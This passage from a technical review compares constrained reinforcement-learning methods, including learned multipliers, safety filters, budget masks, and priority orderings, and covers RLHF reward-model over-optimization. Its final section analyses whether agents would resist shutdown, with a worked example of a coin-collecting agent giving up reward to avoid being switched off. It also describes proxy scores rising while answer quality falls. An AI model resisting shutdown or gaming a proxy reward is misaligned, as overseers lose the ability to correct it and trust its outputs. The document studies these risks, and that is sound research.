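The guard was almost entirely responsible for enforcing the limits. With it in place, costs stayed within the tightened budgets and both multipliers remained at zero throughout training. Losing the multipliers therefore can't explain the extra 15 hours outside the band with a fixed penalty. Without the guard, the car exceeded its weekly budget in 10.4% of weeks, close to the permitted 10%, but it left undercharged on a third of all days because a weekly budget allows many small shortfalls.

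The researchers also tested the multipliers with the guard's charging rule switched off. The full method then exceeded the car's weekly budget in 12.7% of weeks, compared with 65.4% for a version with an ordinary average budget and a simpler cost critic. A fixed penalty exceeded the budget in only 6.2% of weeks and cost less, but the car left undercharged on 258 days instead of 214. The tighter budget clearly helped, but these results give little reason to learn the multiplier rather than fix it.

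Several versions that trained with the guard still left the house outside the band for about 103 hours, which suggests that the equipment set this minimum. A fixed rule based on outdoor temperature decides whether the heat pump can heat, cool or do neither. The simulated house follows the same temperature equation as the guard, so the study doesn't show how well the guard would work with an inaccurate model.

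### A multiplier for each state

A single multiplier sets the same price on deviation everywhere. The coin collector pays as much for a unit of deficit beside the charging pad as it does 50 steps away, where the deficit is far more dangerous. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a multiplier λ(s). The policy then maximizes

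E[V(s) − λ(s)(V_C(s) − d)]

where V(s) and V_C(s) are the expected return and cost from state s.

Like a single multiplier, λ(s) falls to zero where the limit has no effect and keeps growing where no policy can meet it, so it can show in which individual states a violation is unavoidable. For example, a car that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, so no policy can prevent a collision with an obstacle 30 meters ahead.

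Ma and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks in which at most 10% of an episode's steps could be dangerous. The final policies broke this limit in 3 and 8 of 100 test episodes, compared with 47 to 69 for two methods that each used a single multiplier. Their returns were lower, at 17.1 against 18.8 and 20.5 in one task, and 7.5 against 11.0 and 12.5 in the other. They averaged only about 6% dangerous steps, so general caution may explain some of the improvement. A stricter budget with a single multiplier might have had a similar effect.

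Oscillation remains a problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a single multiplier already lags behind the policy, and that using a network to set the multipliers makes oscillation harder to control. An update for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states, so a correction for a low battery far from the pad can raise the multiplier for a low battery beside it. When the policy learns to avoid a dangerous state, that state becomes rare in the training data, and the network may stop assigning it a high multiplier.

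Changing the network's weights in the direction of the violation also doesn't change each λ(s) by the intended amount. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a target for each state,

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

and train the network to match it. F(s) is the expected discounted number of future violations from s, and ρ is the weight of a quadratic penalty. This penalty, the same device as in the augmented Lagrangian for a single multiplier, acts on violations immediately while the network catches up. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% at a time if violations stay too large, up to a maximum of 5.

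The convergence proof assumes that networks can represent the functions exactly, that return is concave in the policy and that cost is convex. Neural-network policies generally don't meet these conditions. In experiments on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, the method had the best overall balance of return and cost, and its training curves were much steadier than those of the earlier multiplier network. A version that kept the quadratic penalty but went back to gradient updates oscillated more, so matching a target seems to add stability beyond what the penalty provides.

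The learned multipliers also made physical sense. When the robot moved faster, its braking distance grew, and so did the region of high multipliers around each obstacle. At high speed, the earlier network rated almost the whole area as dangerous.

The theory requires F(s) to be zero, but the experiments allowed values up to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. With their discount factor of 0.99, a one-step violation that is certain to happen 230 steps ahead counts as just under 0.1, so it falls within the limit. That is a long warning for a robot near an obstacle but may be too short for a battery that takes thousands of steps to drain.

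### States from which recovery is possible

An agent inside its band may be unable to stay there. A coin collector with an energy of 45 is inside its band of 40 to 60, but if the nearest pad is 50 steps away, its battery will run out whatever it does.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues require the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be zero. They consider the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A perfect *safety filter* allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in this set and replaces all others.

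If the coin collector fails only when its energy reaches zero, its energy must exceed the number of steps to the nearest pad. If it were 12 steps from the pad with an energy of 13, the filter would allow it to move only toward the pad. If energy also had a hard upper limit, the filter would have to block any charge that would raise energy above that limit.

Oh and colleagues proved that an agent that trains and operates behind a perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The agent needs no multiplier, because the filter enforces the limits and the reward covers only the task. In their Safety-Gymnasium experiments, the filtered agents never violated the limits during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

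The proof assumes that the world's rules don't change, which isn't true when a battery ages. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists. *FAITH* (2026) includes a similar result but learns its filter from data, and cautions that the result doesn't guarantee the safety of the deployed controller because the learned filter is only approximate.

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter later blocks. In the Wellington ablation, adding the filter only after training nearly doubled the hours outside the comfort band. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during and after training, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. The critic should learn from the action the agent carried out, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because otherwise it attributes results to actions the agent never took.

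A policy can also come to depend on its filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), robots trained with only a filter did well while it was active and much worse without it. Adding a safety term to the reward during training produced a policy that could reach its goal without the filter.

### Masks that track the remaining budget

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. It can enforce a budget on every run if the agent tracks how much it has used. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, apply it to simulated mobile-phone networks. Each base station has enough energy to be active for 60% of 10,000 time slots, and each user can switch stations only a limited number of times. When a station has less energy left than one more active slot would use, the mask forces it to stay off, so it can never exceed its energy budget.

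Jeong and colleagues apply the mask only after training, so that violations still occur during training and the multipliers or other learned penalties can adjust to them. Without the mask, every learned method, including those with multipliers, exceeded a budget in at least 96% of test runs.

The mask guarantees that total energy use stays within the budget, but it doesn't spread that use sensibly over time. Two simple controllers that didn't learn used up their energy early and left about 40% of slots with no active station. With the same mask, policies trained with multipliers left 5% to 14% of slots with no active station. Learning still matters under a hard limit because it determines when the agent uses its energy.

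Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the remaining budget over the remaining steps. An action at step t may cost at most

(d − cost so far)/(T − t)

where T is the length of the run, and the limit becomes stricter in risky traffic. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, the first limit is 0.025. A graded cost can stay below this, but a yes-or-no cost of 1 can't, so the rule would forbid every violation until about the last 25 steps.

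Tomashevskiy added this rule to driving policies already trained without a safety constraint. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. Policies trained with a constraint would have been a stronger baseline.

Masks of this kind suit limits on consumption better than they suit homeostatic needs. A base station can always avoid further cost by switching off, but a coin collector that is already outside its band incurs a deviation cost on the next step whatever it does, so no mask can keep its total cost from rising.

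### What each method requires

| Method | Model or measurements | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance constraint with a tighter average budget | Enough runs to estimate the average and spread of the cost | Room in the budget for the safety margin |
| Robust version | The same, plus a limit on how strongly the cost depends on uncertain events | A true distribution close enough to the assumed one |
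| Multiplier for each state | No model, but reliable cost estimates throughout the state space | A policy that can meet the limit from that state |
| Wellington guard | A model of the next step and known equipment limits | Enough heating or charging power to correct the action |
| Perfect safety filter | The full set of recoverable states | A recoverable starting state |
| Remaining-budget mask | The cost of each action in advance | An action that costs nothing whenever the budget runs out |
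| Per-step share of the budget | An estimate of each action's cost | A fallback action below the current limit |

A guard suits batteries and heating systems because a designer can often measure how fast they drain, charge or warm up. The body's response to insulin is harder to predict, so a guard could wrongly allow or block an action. If an agent is already in a state it cannot recover from, no method in the table can restore the guarantee. A policy trained with state-wise multipliers can at best choose the least harmful action available.

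## Target values for reward scores in language-model training

Too little or too much charge harms a battery. Similarly, raising some learned quantities helps up to a point and does damage beyond it. Researchers who train language models have used learned multipliers to hold such a quantity at a target.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or *token*, at a time. A common way to adapt one is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score. Because the score only approximates human judgment, it can keep rising after the responses start to get worse, for example by becoming too wordy. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

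Studying the effect with constant human ratings would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained an ordinary reward model, the *proxy*, on the gold model's judgments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because real human preferences are also too complex for the proxy to capture fully.

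One cause is that training leads the language model to write responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of response pairs that resembled the proxy's training data and on 58% to 62% of pairs that didn't, compared with 50% for random guessing.

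### Holding a score at its peak

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed finding the reward score at which quality peaks and keeping the model at that score. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two scores to compare its line with the one a person had written. METEOR measures the overlap in wording, and the intent score is 1 if both lines have the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

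The experiment measured quality with an average of six other metrics, three for wording and three for variety. These metrics were chosen because the average fell when either reward score went too high, which made over-optimization easy to study. They were not meant to reproduce human ratings, so the experiment is a better test of the control method than of whether people would prefer the results.

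The targets came from ten training runs, some on METEOR alone and the others on intent alone. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both scores peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. These targets differed from the values at which quality peaked for each score on its own, and they worked better in training.

The next step turns the usual problem around. The scores become constraints, and the quantity to maximize is closeness to the original model, measured by the negative of the *KL divergence*, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from their original values. If Jᵢ is the average of score i and θᵢ is its target, the Lagrangian is

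L = −KL + Σᵢ ξᵢ(Jᵢ − θᵢ)

and each multiplier follows

ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + η(θᵢ − Jᵢ)

Here the multiplier ξ can be positive or negative. With η = 1, an intent score of 0.40 raises its multiplier by 0.08, and a score of 0.50 lowers it by 0.02. While ξ is positive, a higher score increases the model's reward. If the score stays above its target for long enough, ξ becomes negative and a higher score reduces the reward. A multiplier with a minimum of zero can stop rewarding a higher score but can't penalize one.

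To keep the multipliers from growing too large, Moskovitz and colleagues passed each one through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With w = tanh(ξ), the policy update uses the combined advantage

A = (2 − w₁ − w₂)A_KL + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

If both scores remain below their targets, w₁ and w₂ approach 1 and the weight on the KL term, which keeps the model close to the original, approaches zero. This explains why, in tests with targets 10% too high, training ignored the KL term and over-optimized the scores. With targets 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but leveled off sooner.

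They compared four versions of the idea:

| Version | Quantity to maximize | Condition on each score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed multipliers | Closeness to the original model | Equal to its target | Highest quality at the end of training |
| Lower limits | Closeness to the original model | At least its target | Almost as good, but intent rose past its target |
| Upper limits | Weighted sum of the scores | At most its target | Lower quality, with unstable multipliers |
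| Fixed penalty | Negative squared distance from the targets | None | Lower quality than the top two versions |

The fixed penalty may have done badly partly because it applies to each response separately. A response that matches the intent scores 1, and its squared distance from the target of 0.48 is 0.27. One that doesn't match scores 0, and its squared distance is 0.23, so the penalty is smaller for the wrong intent. The signed multiplier avoids this problem because it acts on the average, and an average of 0.48 means that 48% of responses match. But it lets high and low scores cancel, as signed deviations did for the agent that needed three apples.

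The multipliers still oscillated. Moskovitz and colleagues note that oscillation is worse when a target lies in the middle of a score's range, and that averaging over several runs can hide it. Homeostatic needs may be prone to this problem because their set points usually lie in the middle. With signed multipliers, the METEOR multiplier swung at times but also had long stable periods. Moskovitz and colleagues also trained three models for three times the usual length. Quality held up better than with fixed weights, but one run became unstable at about twice the usual length, when its quality fell and its METEOR score dropped below the target.

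Finding the targets took far more training than using them. Another version needs less training because it searches for the targets during a single run. It keeps three pairs of targets, trains the model toward each pair, and measures the quality of the results, then replaces the worst pair with one nearer the better two or beyond them. This version took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten exploratory runs and the final run, and the quality was still high. However, few pairs of targets were achievable in this task, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

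### The same method with a larger model

Dai and colleagues re-implemented the signed method to compare it with their own. They trained Alpaca-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, using a single learned reward model instead of METEOR and intent. They located the peak in several runs and used the lowest peak as the target.

The tanh function made the multiplier slow to change because it is nearly flat close to its limits. Large batches also meant few updates, so the multiplier stayed high for too long after the score had reached its target, with the same delay in the other direction. If an update moves the multiplier by 0.1 when it is near zero, a multiplier of 0.96 needs about 70 updates to return to zero under the original update rule. Dai and colleagues replaced tanh with clipping at −1 and 1, which would reduce this to about ten.

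With clipping, the proxy score stayed near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Response lengths also varied more unpredictably than with any other method tested. A fixed average score evidently doesn't constrain the responses much, since very different sets of responses can share the same average. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to show where over-optimization begins.

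The study's own method sets no target. It assigns a very low value to tokens that would be improbable in the reward model's training data, which keeps the language model to outputs whose scores are more reliable. With this method, both the proxy and gold scores rose throughout training. The constrained method was only a baseline, so more tuning might have improved it. But tuning the multiplier would not make the proxy score a better measure of quality.

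### A fixed penalty for exceeding the limit

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their training method guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies produced during training, not for the final one. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make this a central objection to learned multipliers, because averaging the parameters of large language models is not feasible.

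Their target is Safe RLHF, a method that maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping the expected harmfulness cost below a limit. They drop the learned multiplier and maximize

J − λ max(0, J_C − d)

with a fixed λ. The penalty applies only above the limit, so λ has to be large enough but doesn't have to be exactly right. The upkeep robot shows the difference. Its correct multiplier is 2.5. With an ordinary fixed multiplier of 4, it would spend 80% of its time on upkeep, although its budget requires only 50%. With this penalty, the best share is exactly 50% for any λ of 2.5 or more.

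The guarantee holds because the best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the best policy under the penalized objective must do at least as well on that objective. Its penalty therefore can't exceed the extra reward it gains over the policy within the limit. That gain is at most R, the full range of the rewards, so the violation is at most R/λ. Pandit and colleagues use the largest absolute reward instead of R, which makes their bound too small by up to a factor of two when rewards can be negative.

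This guarantee is weaker in practice because it applies to the best policy for the penalized objective, which training may not find. To keep the violation below 0.01 with a reward range of 10, λ would have to be 1,000, whereas Pandit and colleagues use a moderate value chosen by trial. The limit is also on the average cost, so single responses can still exceed it.

A large λ also makes the policy jump around the limit, because the penalty switches on and off there. If the upkeep robot's policy moves at the rate used earlier, 0.01, a λ of 4 makes its share of upkeep jump by 6 to 10 percentage points at a time around 50%. With a λ of 100, one update from just below 50% would move it to constant upkeep. Smaller policy steps reduce the jumps but slow learning.

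In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new method's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the model that scores harmfulness, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### Anticipating the next violation

Another solution keeps the learned multiplier but changes how it is updated. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) use an "optimistic" method, which first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses these predictions to correct the actual updates.

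In their experiments, the multiplier's update replaces the current violation g_t with

2g_t − g_{t−1}

If the violation has just fallen from 4 to 3, the update uses 2 instead of 3, so the multiplier starts to grow more slowly before the violation reaches zero. Over training, these updates add up to the sum of the violations plus the latest violation, apart from a constant. This is the proportional-integral control described earlier, with the same gain for both terms. Increasing the damping therefore also makes the multiplier change faster. The classical augmented Lagrangian has the same drawback.

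Li and colleagues proved that the final policy and multiplier converge to the best solution and that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each update. The proof assumes strict feasibility and a policy that can assign any probability to each response. For a neural network, they proved convergence only to a region around the best solution. The size of that region depends on errors in the policy updates and on the smallest probability of any response, which is very small for long responses.

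They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose learning rates large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and ended with better reward and safety scores. This shows that it tolerates large steps, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary method. They used standard policy updates and corrected only the multiplier, so the experiment didn't test the full algorithm in the proof. The scores also came from learned reward and cost models, so over-optimization could have gone unnoticed.

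*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the language model's weights unchanged. Its method uses a small set of prompts to find one multiplier, λ, then ranks several candidate responses by r − λc and returns the top one. In the paper's theory, the expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the right value without oscillating. The link between λ and the cost limit is exact only for methods that score whole responses, and λ is a reasonable guess for methods that adjust one token at a time.

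All three methods enforce one-sided limits. Li and colleagues update the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, so their version would need changes to hold a score at a target from both sides.

### How a score target differs from a set point

A score target resembles a set point because the score can be too low or too high, and a signed multiplier corrects it in either direction. Targets can also conflict, as needs do. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model could not reach a very high METEOR score and a very low intent score at the same time.

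Nothing drains a reward score the way each step drains a battery. A language model's weights stop changing when training ends, so its average score stays about the same on similar prompts. During training, the KL term acts somewhat like a drain, because it pulls the model back toward its original behavior when the multipliers weaken. The model also can't observe its average score the way a coin collector observes its energy, so only the training algorithm can correct the score.

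A score target is also less certain than a battery's safe range, which a designer can often learn from the manufacturer. The designer has to estimate the score target from training runs and an imperfect measure of quality. Unlike batteries at the same charge, which are in much the same condition whichever policy charged them, two language models with the same score can differ greatly in quality. The best target may therefore change with the reward model, the language model or the prompts, and the designer would then have to estimate it again.

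## Constraints compared with other ways of combining needs and tasks

A designer who has chosen a target for a battery or a reward score can pursue it without a learned multiplier. The main alternatives are to fix the weight on deviation from the target, use a penalty that steepens as deviation grows, rank the needs above the task, and give each need its own learner.

### Fixed weights

The weighted-sum method maximizes J − wJ_C, where the designer chooses w once. The upkeep robot follows the same policy with a weight of 2.5 as with a budget of 2, and spends half its time on upkeep.

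A fixed weight and a budget give different results when the task rewards change. If all task rewards triple, the weighted sum becomes 30(1 − p²) − 10(1 − p), which is largest when upkeep takes a sixth of the robot's time, and the cost rises to 3.33. With a budget of 2, the multiplier rises to 7.5 and the cost stays at 2, but the multiplier adapts only while training continues. If the rewards instead fall to a third of their original size, the fixed weight makes the robot spend all its time on upkeep, although the budget would let it work half the time.

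Holding the cost at 2 is clearly right if the designer has only changed the score for each parcel from one point to three, but less clearly so if parcels have become three times as valuable. In that case the fixed-weight robot earns 29.2 and the constrained robot 22.5, and the owner might accept more battery wear for the difference.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, consider weighted sums suitable when all objectives have comparable units, such as money, which they say is seldom true. They also note that a weighted sum can reach only some of the best trade-offs. The monitoring problem, which no fixed weights solve, is one example. Adding a middle route with 6.5 coins and a cost of 5 to the coin collector's choices gives another. This route beats the rich one only if w is above 1.17, and it beats the poor one only if w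 is below 0.83, so no weight selects it. A CMDP with a budget of 5 doesn't select it either, because randomizing between the other two routes earns 7 coins on average. But the middle route's cost never exceeds 5, and the designer may value that more than an extra half coin on average.

### Penalties that grow steeper

Pihlakas compares an agent's needs to the constraints in scheduling and similar optimization problems, and its task to the quantity being maximized. But in this view most needs are "soft" constraints, which an agent may trade off up to a point. The exponentially growing weights described earlier are meant to limit these trade-offs.

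The upkeep robot can show how soft such a penalty is. The table compares a fixed weight with a squared penalty of 0.625c² and an exponential one of 0.338eᶜ, where c is the robot's total cost. With these numbers, one more unit of cost carries a price of 2.5 in all three cases when the cost is 2. Each cell gives the cost of the best policy:

| Task rewards | Fixed weight | Squared | Exponential | Learned multiplier |
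| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 0 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2 (λ = 0.83) |
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 (λ = 2.5) |
| Tripled | 3.33 | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2 (λ = 7.5) |
| Ten times | 3.80 | 3.64 | 3.28 | 2 (λ = 25) |

Steeper penalties hold the cost closer to its original level, but a large enough reward still moves it. A soft penalty has an advantage over a constraint when no policy can meet the budget. Suppose the robot wears out, and upkeep now lowers its cost only from 4 to 2.5. Under the constraint, the multiplier rises until the robot does only upkeep, so it earns nothing and is still over budget. With the squared penalty, it spends about a third of its time on upkeep and earns 8.9, at a cost of 3.5. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas warns that a need an agent can never satisfy could take up all of its attention.

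The formula in that essay squares the deviation of each variable and sums the results, whereas the table applies the penalty to the robot's total cost. The agent still trades that sum against the task at a fixed rate. Suppose an agent earns 5 coins for each unit it strays from its set point, and the penalty is a quarter of the squared deviation. The agent then stops at a deviation of 10, or at 30 if the coins triple. If the penalty's slope instead doubled with each unit of deviation, tripling the coins would make the agent go only about 1.6 units further.

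A designer can combine a steep penalty with a budget, for example by setting a budget for a squared cost. The multiplier then sets the exchange rate between the squared cost and coins. Within a run, the squared cost rises as the battery runs down, but the multiplier doesn't.

A penalty function can also be steep for losses and flatten out for gains. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested a function that turns a gain of x into ln(x + 1) and a loss of x into 1 − eˣ, then adds up the results for all objectives. A gain of 4.6 in one objective offsets a loss of 1 in another, but offsetting a loss of 2 takes a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 takes about 194 million. The function therefore allows trade-offs when losses are small but is almost as strict as a hard limit when they are larger. The size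 of loss at which it becomes strict depends on the units, which the designer still has to choose.

### Priority orderings

The strictest alternative ranks the needs above the task. Tercan and Prabhu define a *thresholded lexicographic ordering* as one in which every objective except the last (normally the task) has a threshold, and values above the threshold count as equal to it. To compare two policies, we start with the most important objective and move to the next one only if the policies tie.

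For the upkeep robot, the first objective is to keep cost low, with a threshold of 2. A policy with a cost of 2.1 and a return of 7.74 ranks below one with a cost of 0 and a return of 0. Policies with costs of 1 and 2 tie on the first objective, so the one with the higher return ranks higher. When some policy meets every threshold, the order of the needs does not matter, and Tercan and Prabhu point out that the problem is then the same as a CMDP.

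The ordering matters when the needs conflict. Suppose charging and cooling each require 60% of the robot's time. A CMDP has no feasible policy and doesn't specify which need to relax. If charging ranks first in the ordering, the robot spends 60% of its time charging and the remaining 40% cooling. It spends no time on the task, which ranks below cooling, because cooling is still short of its threshold. The designer could instead drop cooling and let the robot work 40% of the time. To find which needs to keep, Tercan and Prabhu describe solving a CMDP with only the most important need, then adding the others in order until no policy can meet them all.

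A variant replaces thresholds with *slack*. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, a threshold of "in 30 minutes" becomes a slack of "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". An agent can always satisfy a slack condition on its most important need, even in an environment where it can't meet any fixed budget. But in a harsh environment, the condition allows large deviations even if the battery would run out.

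Without thresholds or slack, the ordering works badly for an open-ended task. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms, with convergence proofs, that fully maximize the first objective before considering the second. Under this rule the upkeep robot would never work, because any work raises its cost. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) does show one advantage of a strict order. Under certain assumptions, a single unchanging policy is best from every starting state, which is not generally true of CMDPs.

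Thresholds make learning harder. The usual method, *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*, estimates how well each action will serve each objective. At every step it discards the actions that fall short on the first need, then those that fall short on the second, and so on. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow. That equation doesn't hold here because the right action can depend on what the agent has already used up, as it does under a chance constraint, and the method doesn't track this.

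Tercan and Prabhu found that the method also fails in a common type of task, where the agent's most important objective is to reach a goal and the other objectives concern how it gets there. They propose adjusting the policy directly instead. Their algorithm improves the most important objective still below its threshold, and only in directions that don't make the more important ones worse. *LPPG-RL* (2025) also looks for such directions, and samples smaller subproblems during training so that the agent practices all its subtasks evenly.

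Estimation errors are another difficulty. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) used lexicographic rules to choose actions for agents that should do a task without disturbing their surroundings. They found that such rules interact badly with noisy value estimates. A small error in the estimated cost changes a weighted sum only a little, but under a lexicographic rule it can push an action across the threshold and outweigh any difference in task performance.

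Smith and colleagues compared this kind of ordering with their own functions in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The quick way leaves the box stuck in a corner, and a slower way doesn't. The agent's score, which it never sees, falls by 25 for each wall that the box touches at the end. The researchers multiplied the task rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100 and averaged the score over 5,000 training episodes:

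| Task rewards multiplied by | Priority ordering | Squared penalty | Steep losses, flattening gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10.75 | 11.09 | 10.54 |
| 0.1 | 10.69 | −14.77 | 10.81 |
| 1 | 10.91 | −15.35 | 11.06 |
| 10 | 10.63 | −14.68 | 10.83 |
| 100 | 9.90 | −15.17 | 10.86 |

The size of the task rewards hardly affected the ordering, and we would expect the same of a budget. The squared penalty did badly at every reward scale except the smallest. This is weak evidence against squared penalties for set points, because the formula assumes a safety measure that is never positive, and these tests scored *changes* in the agent's impact, which can be positive.

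By contrast, when Smith and colleagues divided the safety measure by ten, all the methods failed in this grid world, including the ordering. A budget has the same weakness if the designer changes the units of the cost without adjusting the budget. Across all four grid worlds, no method was clearly best.

### A separate learner for each need

The methods so far combine needs and task before or while a single agent learns. Zack Dulberg and colleagues, in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, instead gave each of four needs its own learner. Each learner received a reward only when its own variable moved closer to the set point. To choose a move, the agent added the four learners' values for each direction and took the direction with the highest total. They compared this agent with a single network of the same overall size, whose reward was the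 reduction in the combined drive.

The modular agent reached its set points sooner than the single network and needed almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner explores while the others are in control. They also froze one variable at 20, a value neither agent had seen, when its set point was 5. The single network lost control of the other three variables and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

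The agent had no task besides its needs. If a fifth learner collected coins, the agent would add that learner's values to those of the other four, and tripling the value of coins would again shift the balance. This sum weights every learner equally, with all weights set to 1. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a further learner could adjust the weights as conditions change. Learned multipliers would be a simple way to do that, because each need's weight would rise while that need was over budget.

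PPO-Lagrangian resembles this design in having separate critics for reward and cost, but its critics evaluate the policy that the agent actually follows. In standard Q-learning, each learner's values assume that it will choose all later moves itself. An energy learner may therefore assign only a small penalty to one more step away from the charger, because its values assume that the agent will turn back right afterward, when in fact the coin learner may outvote it again. The experiment would hardly have exposed this problem, because its discount factor of 0.5 gave a reward ten steps away about a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. An agent with a distant charger has to give later outcomes much more weight.

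### What the gridworld benchmarks found

The grid worlds by Pihlakas (November 2025 version) are the closest thing to a common test for these methods. The agent moves on a 5-by-5 map. Depending on the test, it has to keep its food, or both food and drink, between a lower and an upper limit, and it may also collect gold and silver without limit.

Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three network designs. Every combination had 100 trials per test, with about a million training steps and then 100 test episodes of 400 steps. The layout either changed between episodes or stayed fixed. For comparison, there was an agent that moved at random, one that followed hand-written rules, and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The table gives the average scores, using the best of the nine trained combinations in each case:

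| Test | Random | Best trained, changing layout | Best trained, fixed layout | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.75 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −72.91 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −169.57 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food, drink and gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −164.60 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
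| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −166.37 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

DQN was almost perfect when more food was always better. Once food had an upper limit as well as a lower one, all the trained agents did about as badly as random play on changing layouts and only somewhat better on fixed ones. The hand-written rules did well in every test in the table, so the needs could be met. The language model's results are much less certain because budget limits allowed only one trial per test.

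Pihlakas did not try a constrained learner, so the benchmarks can't show whether a multiplier would have helped. There is reason to doubt that it would have been enough, because the trained agents failed even with food as the only need and no gold to distract them. This suggests that the weighting of needs against the task wasn't the main problem. PPO scored about −92 in that test on changing layouts, and PPO-Lagrangian is built on PPO. A fair test would start with a learner that can regulate food when food is the only need, then add gold and compare a multiplier with fixed weights.

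Averages can also hide failures. Pihlakas reports cases in which DQN did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

### What the constraint leaves unlimited

A budget limits deviation, but a coin collector within its budget still gains from every further coin. When a need's cost is below its budget, its multiplier is zero, so the agent has no reason to keep the cost that low. For example, the upkeep robot has a budget of 5 and a cost of 4. It would accept a new way of working that earned 0.1 more reward, even if that raised the cost to 5.

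This matters for a broader claim about safety. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas argues that agents with homeostatic goals are safer than agents that maximize something without end. Three parts of the argument bear on constrained agents:

- An agent that has reached its set points is content to stay idle, so it does less damage.
- Extreme effort on one goal pulls the others away from their targets, so the stakes of each goal stay limited.
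- A satisfied agent has little reason to resist people who want to interrupt it or change its goals.

Whether the first claim holds depends on the need. An agent asked for 100 paperclips can stop when it has made them, but an agent whose energy falls at every step has to act again soon. The essay notes that a need can be limited at any one time and still return every day. In a CMDP, the claim fails because the agent goes back to collecting coins when all its needs are met.

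The second claim holds only for side effects that have a budget. For example, if collecting coins drains the battery, the battery's budget limits how hard the agent can work. But if collecting coins damages the floor and no cost measures that damage, the agent gains by ignoring it.

The third claim is the weakest for a constrained agent. Suppose the coin collector earns one coin per step, and someone wants to switch it off for 100 steps. If it could avoid this by giving up 5 coins, doing so would increase its task return, however well its needs were met. A need can add another reason to resist if the battery keeps draining while the agent is off. Pihlakas also proposes goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators, and much of the agent's willingness to be switched off would come from these. They could be added as constraints, but someone would have to find a way to measure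 them.

Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, was that an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips and dislikes effort could make a copy of itself that doesn't dislike effort, and the copy would then guard the paperclips relentlessly. Pihlakas replied that making such a copy has drawbacks, that an agent with many goals would care about the copy's side effects, and that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but not sufficient. A constrained agent raises much the same problem even without a copy, because it already has a goal with no upper limit.

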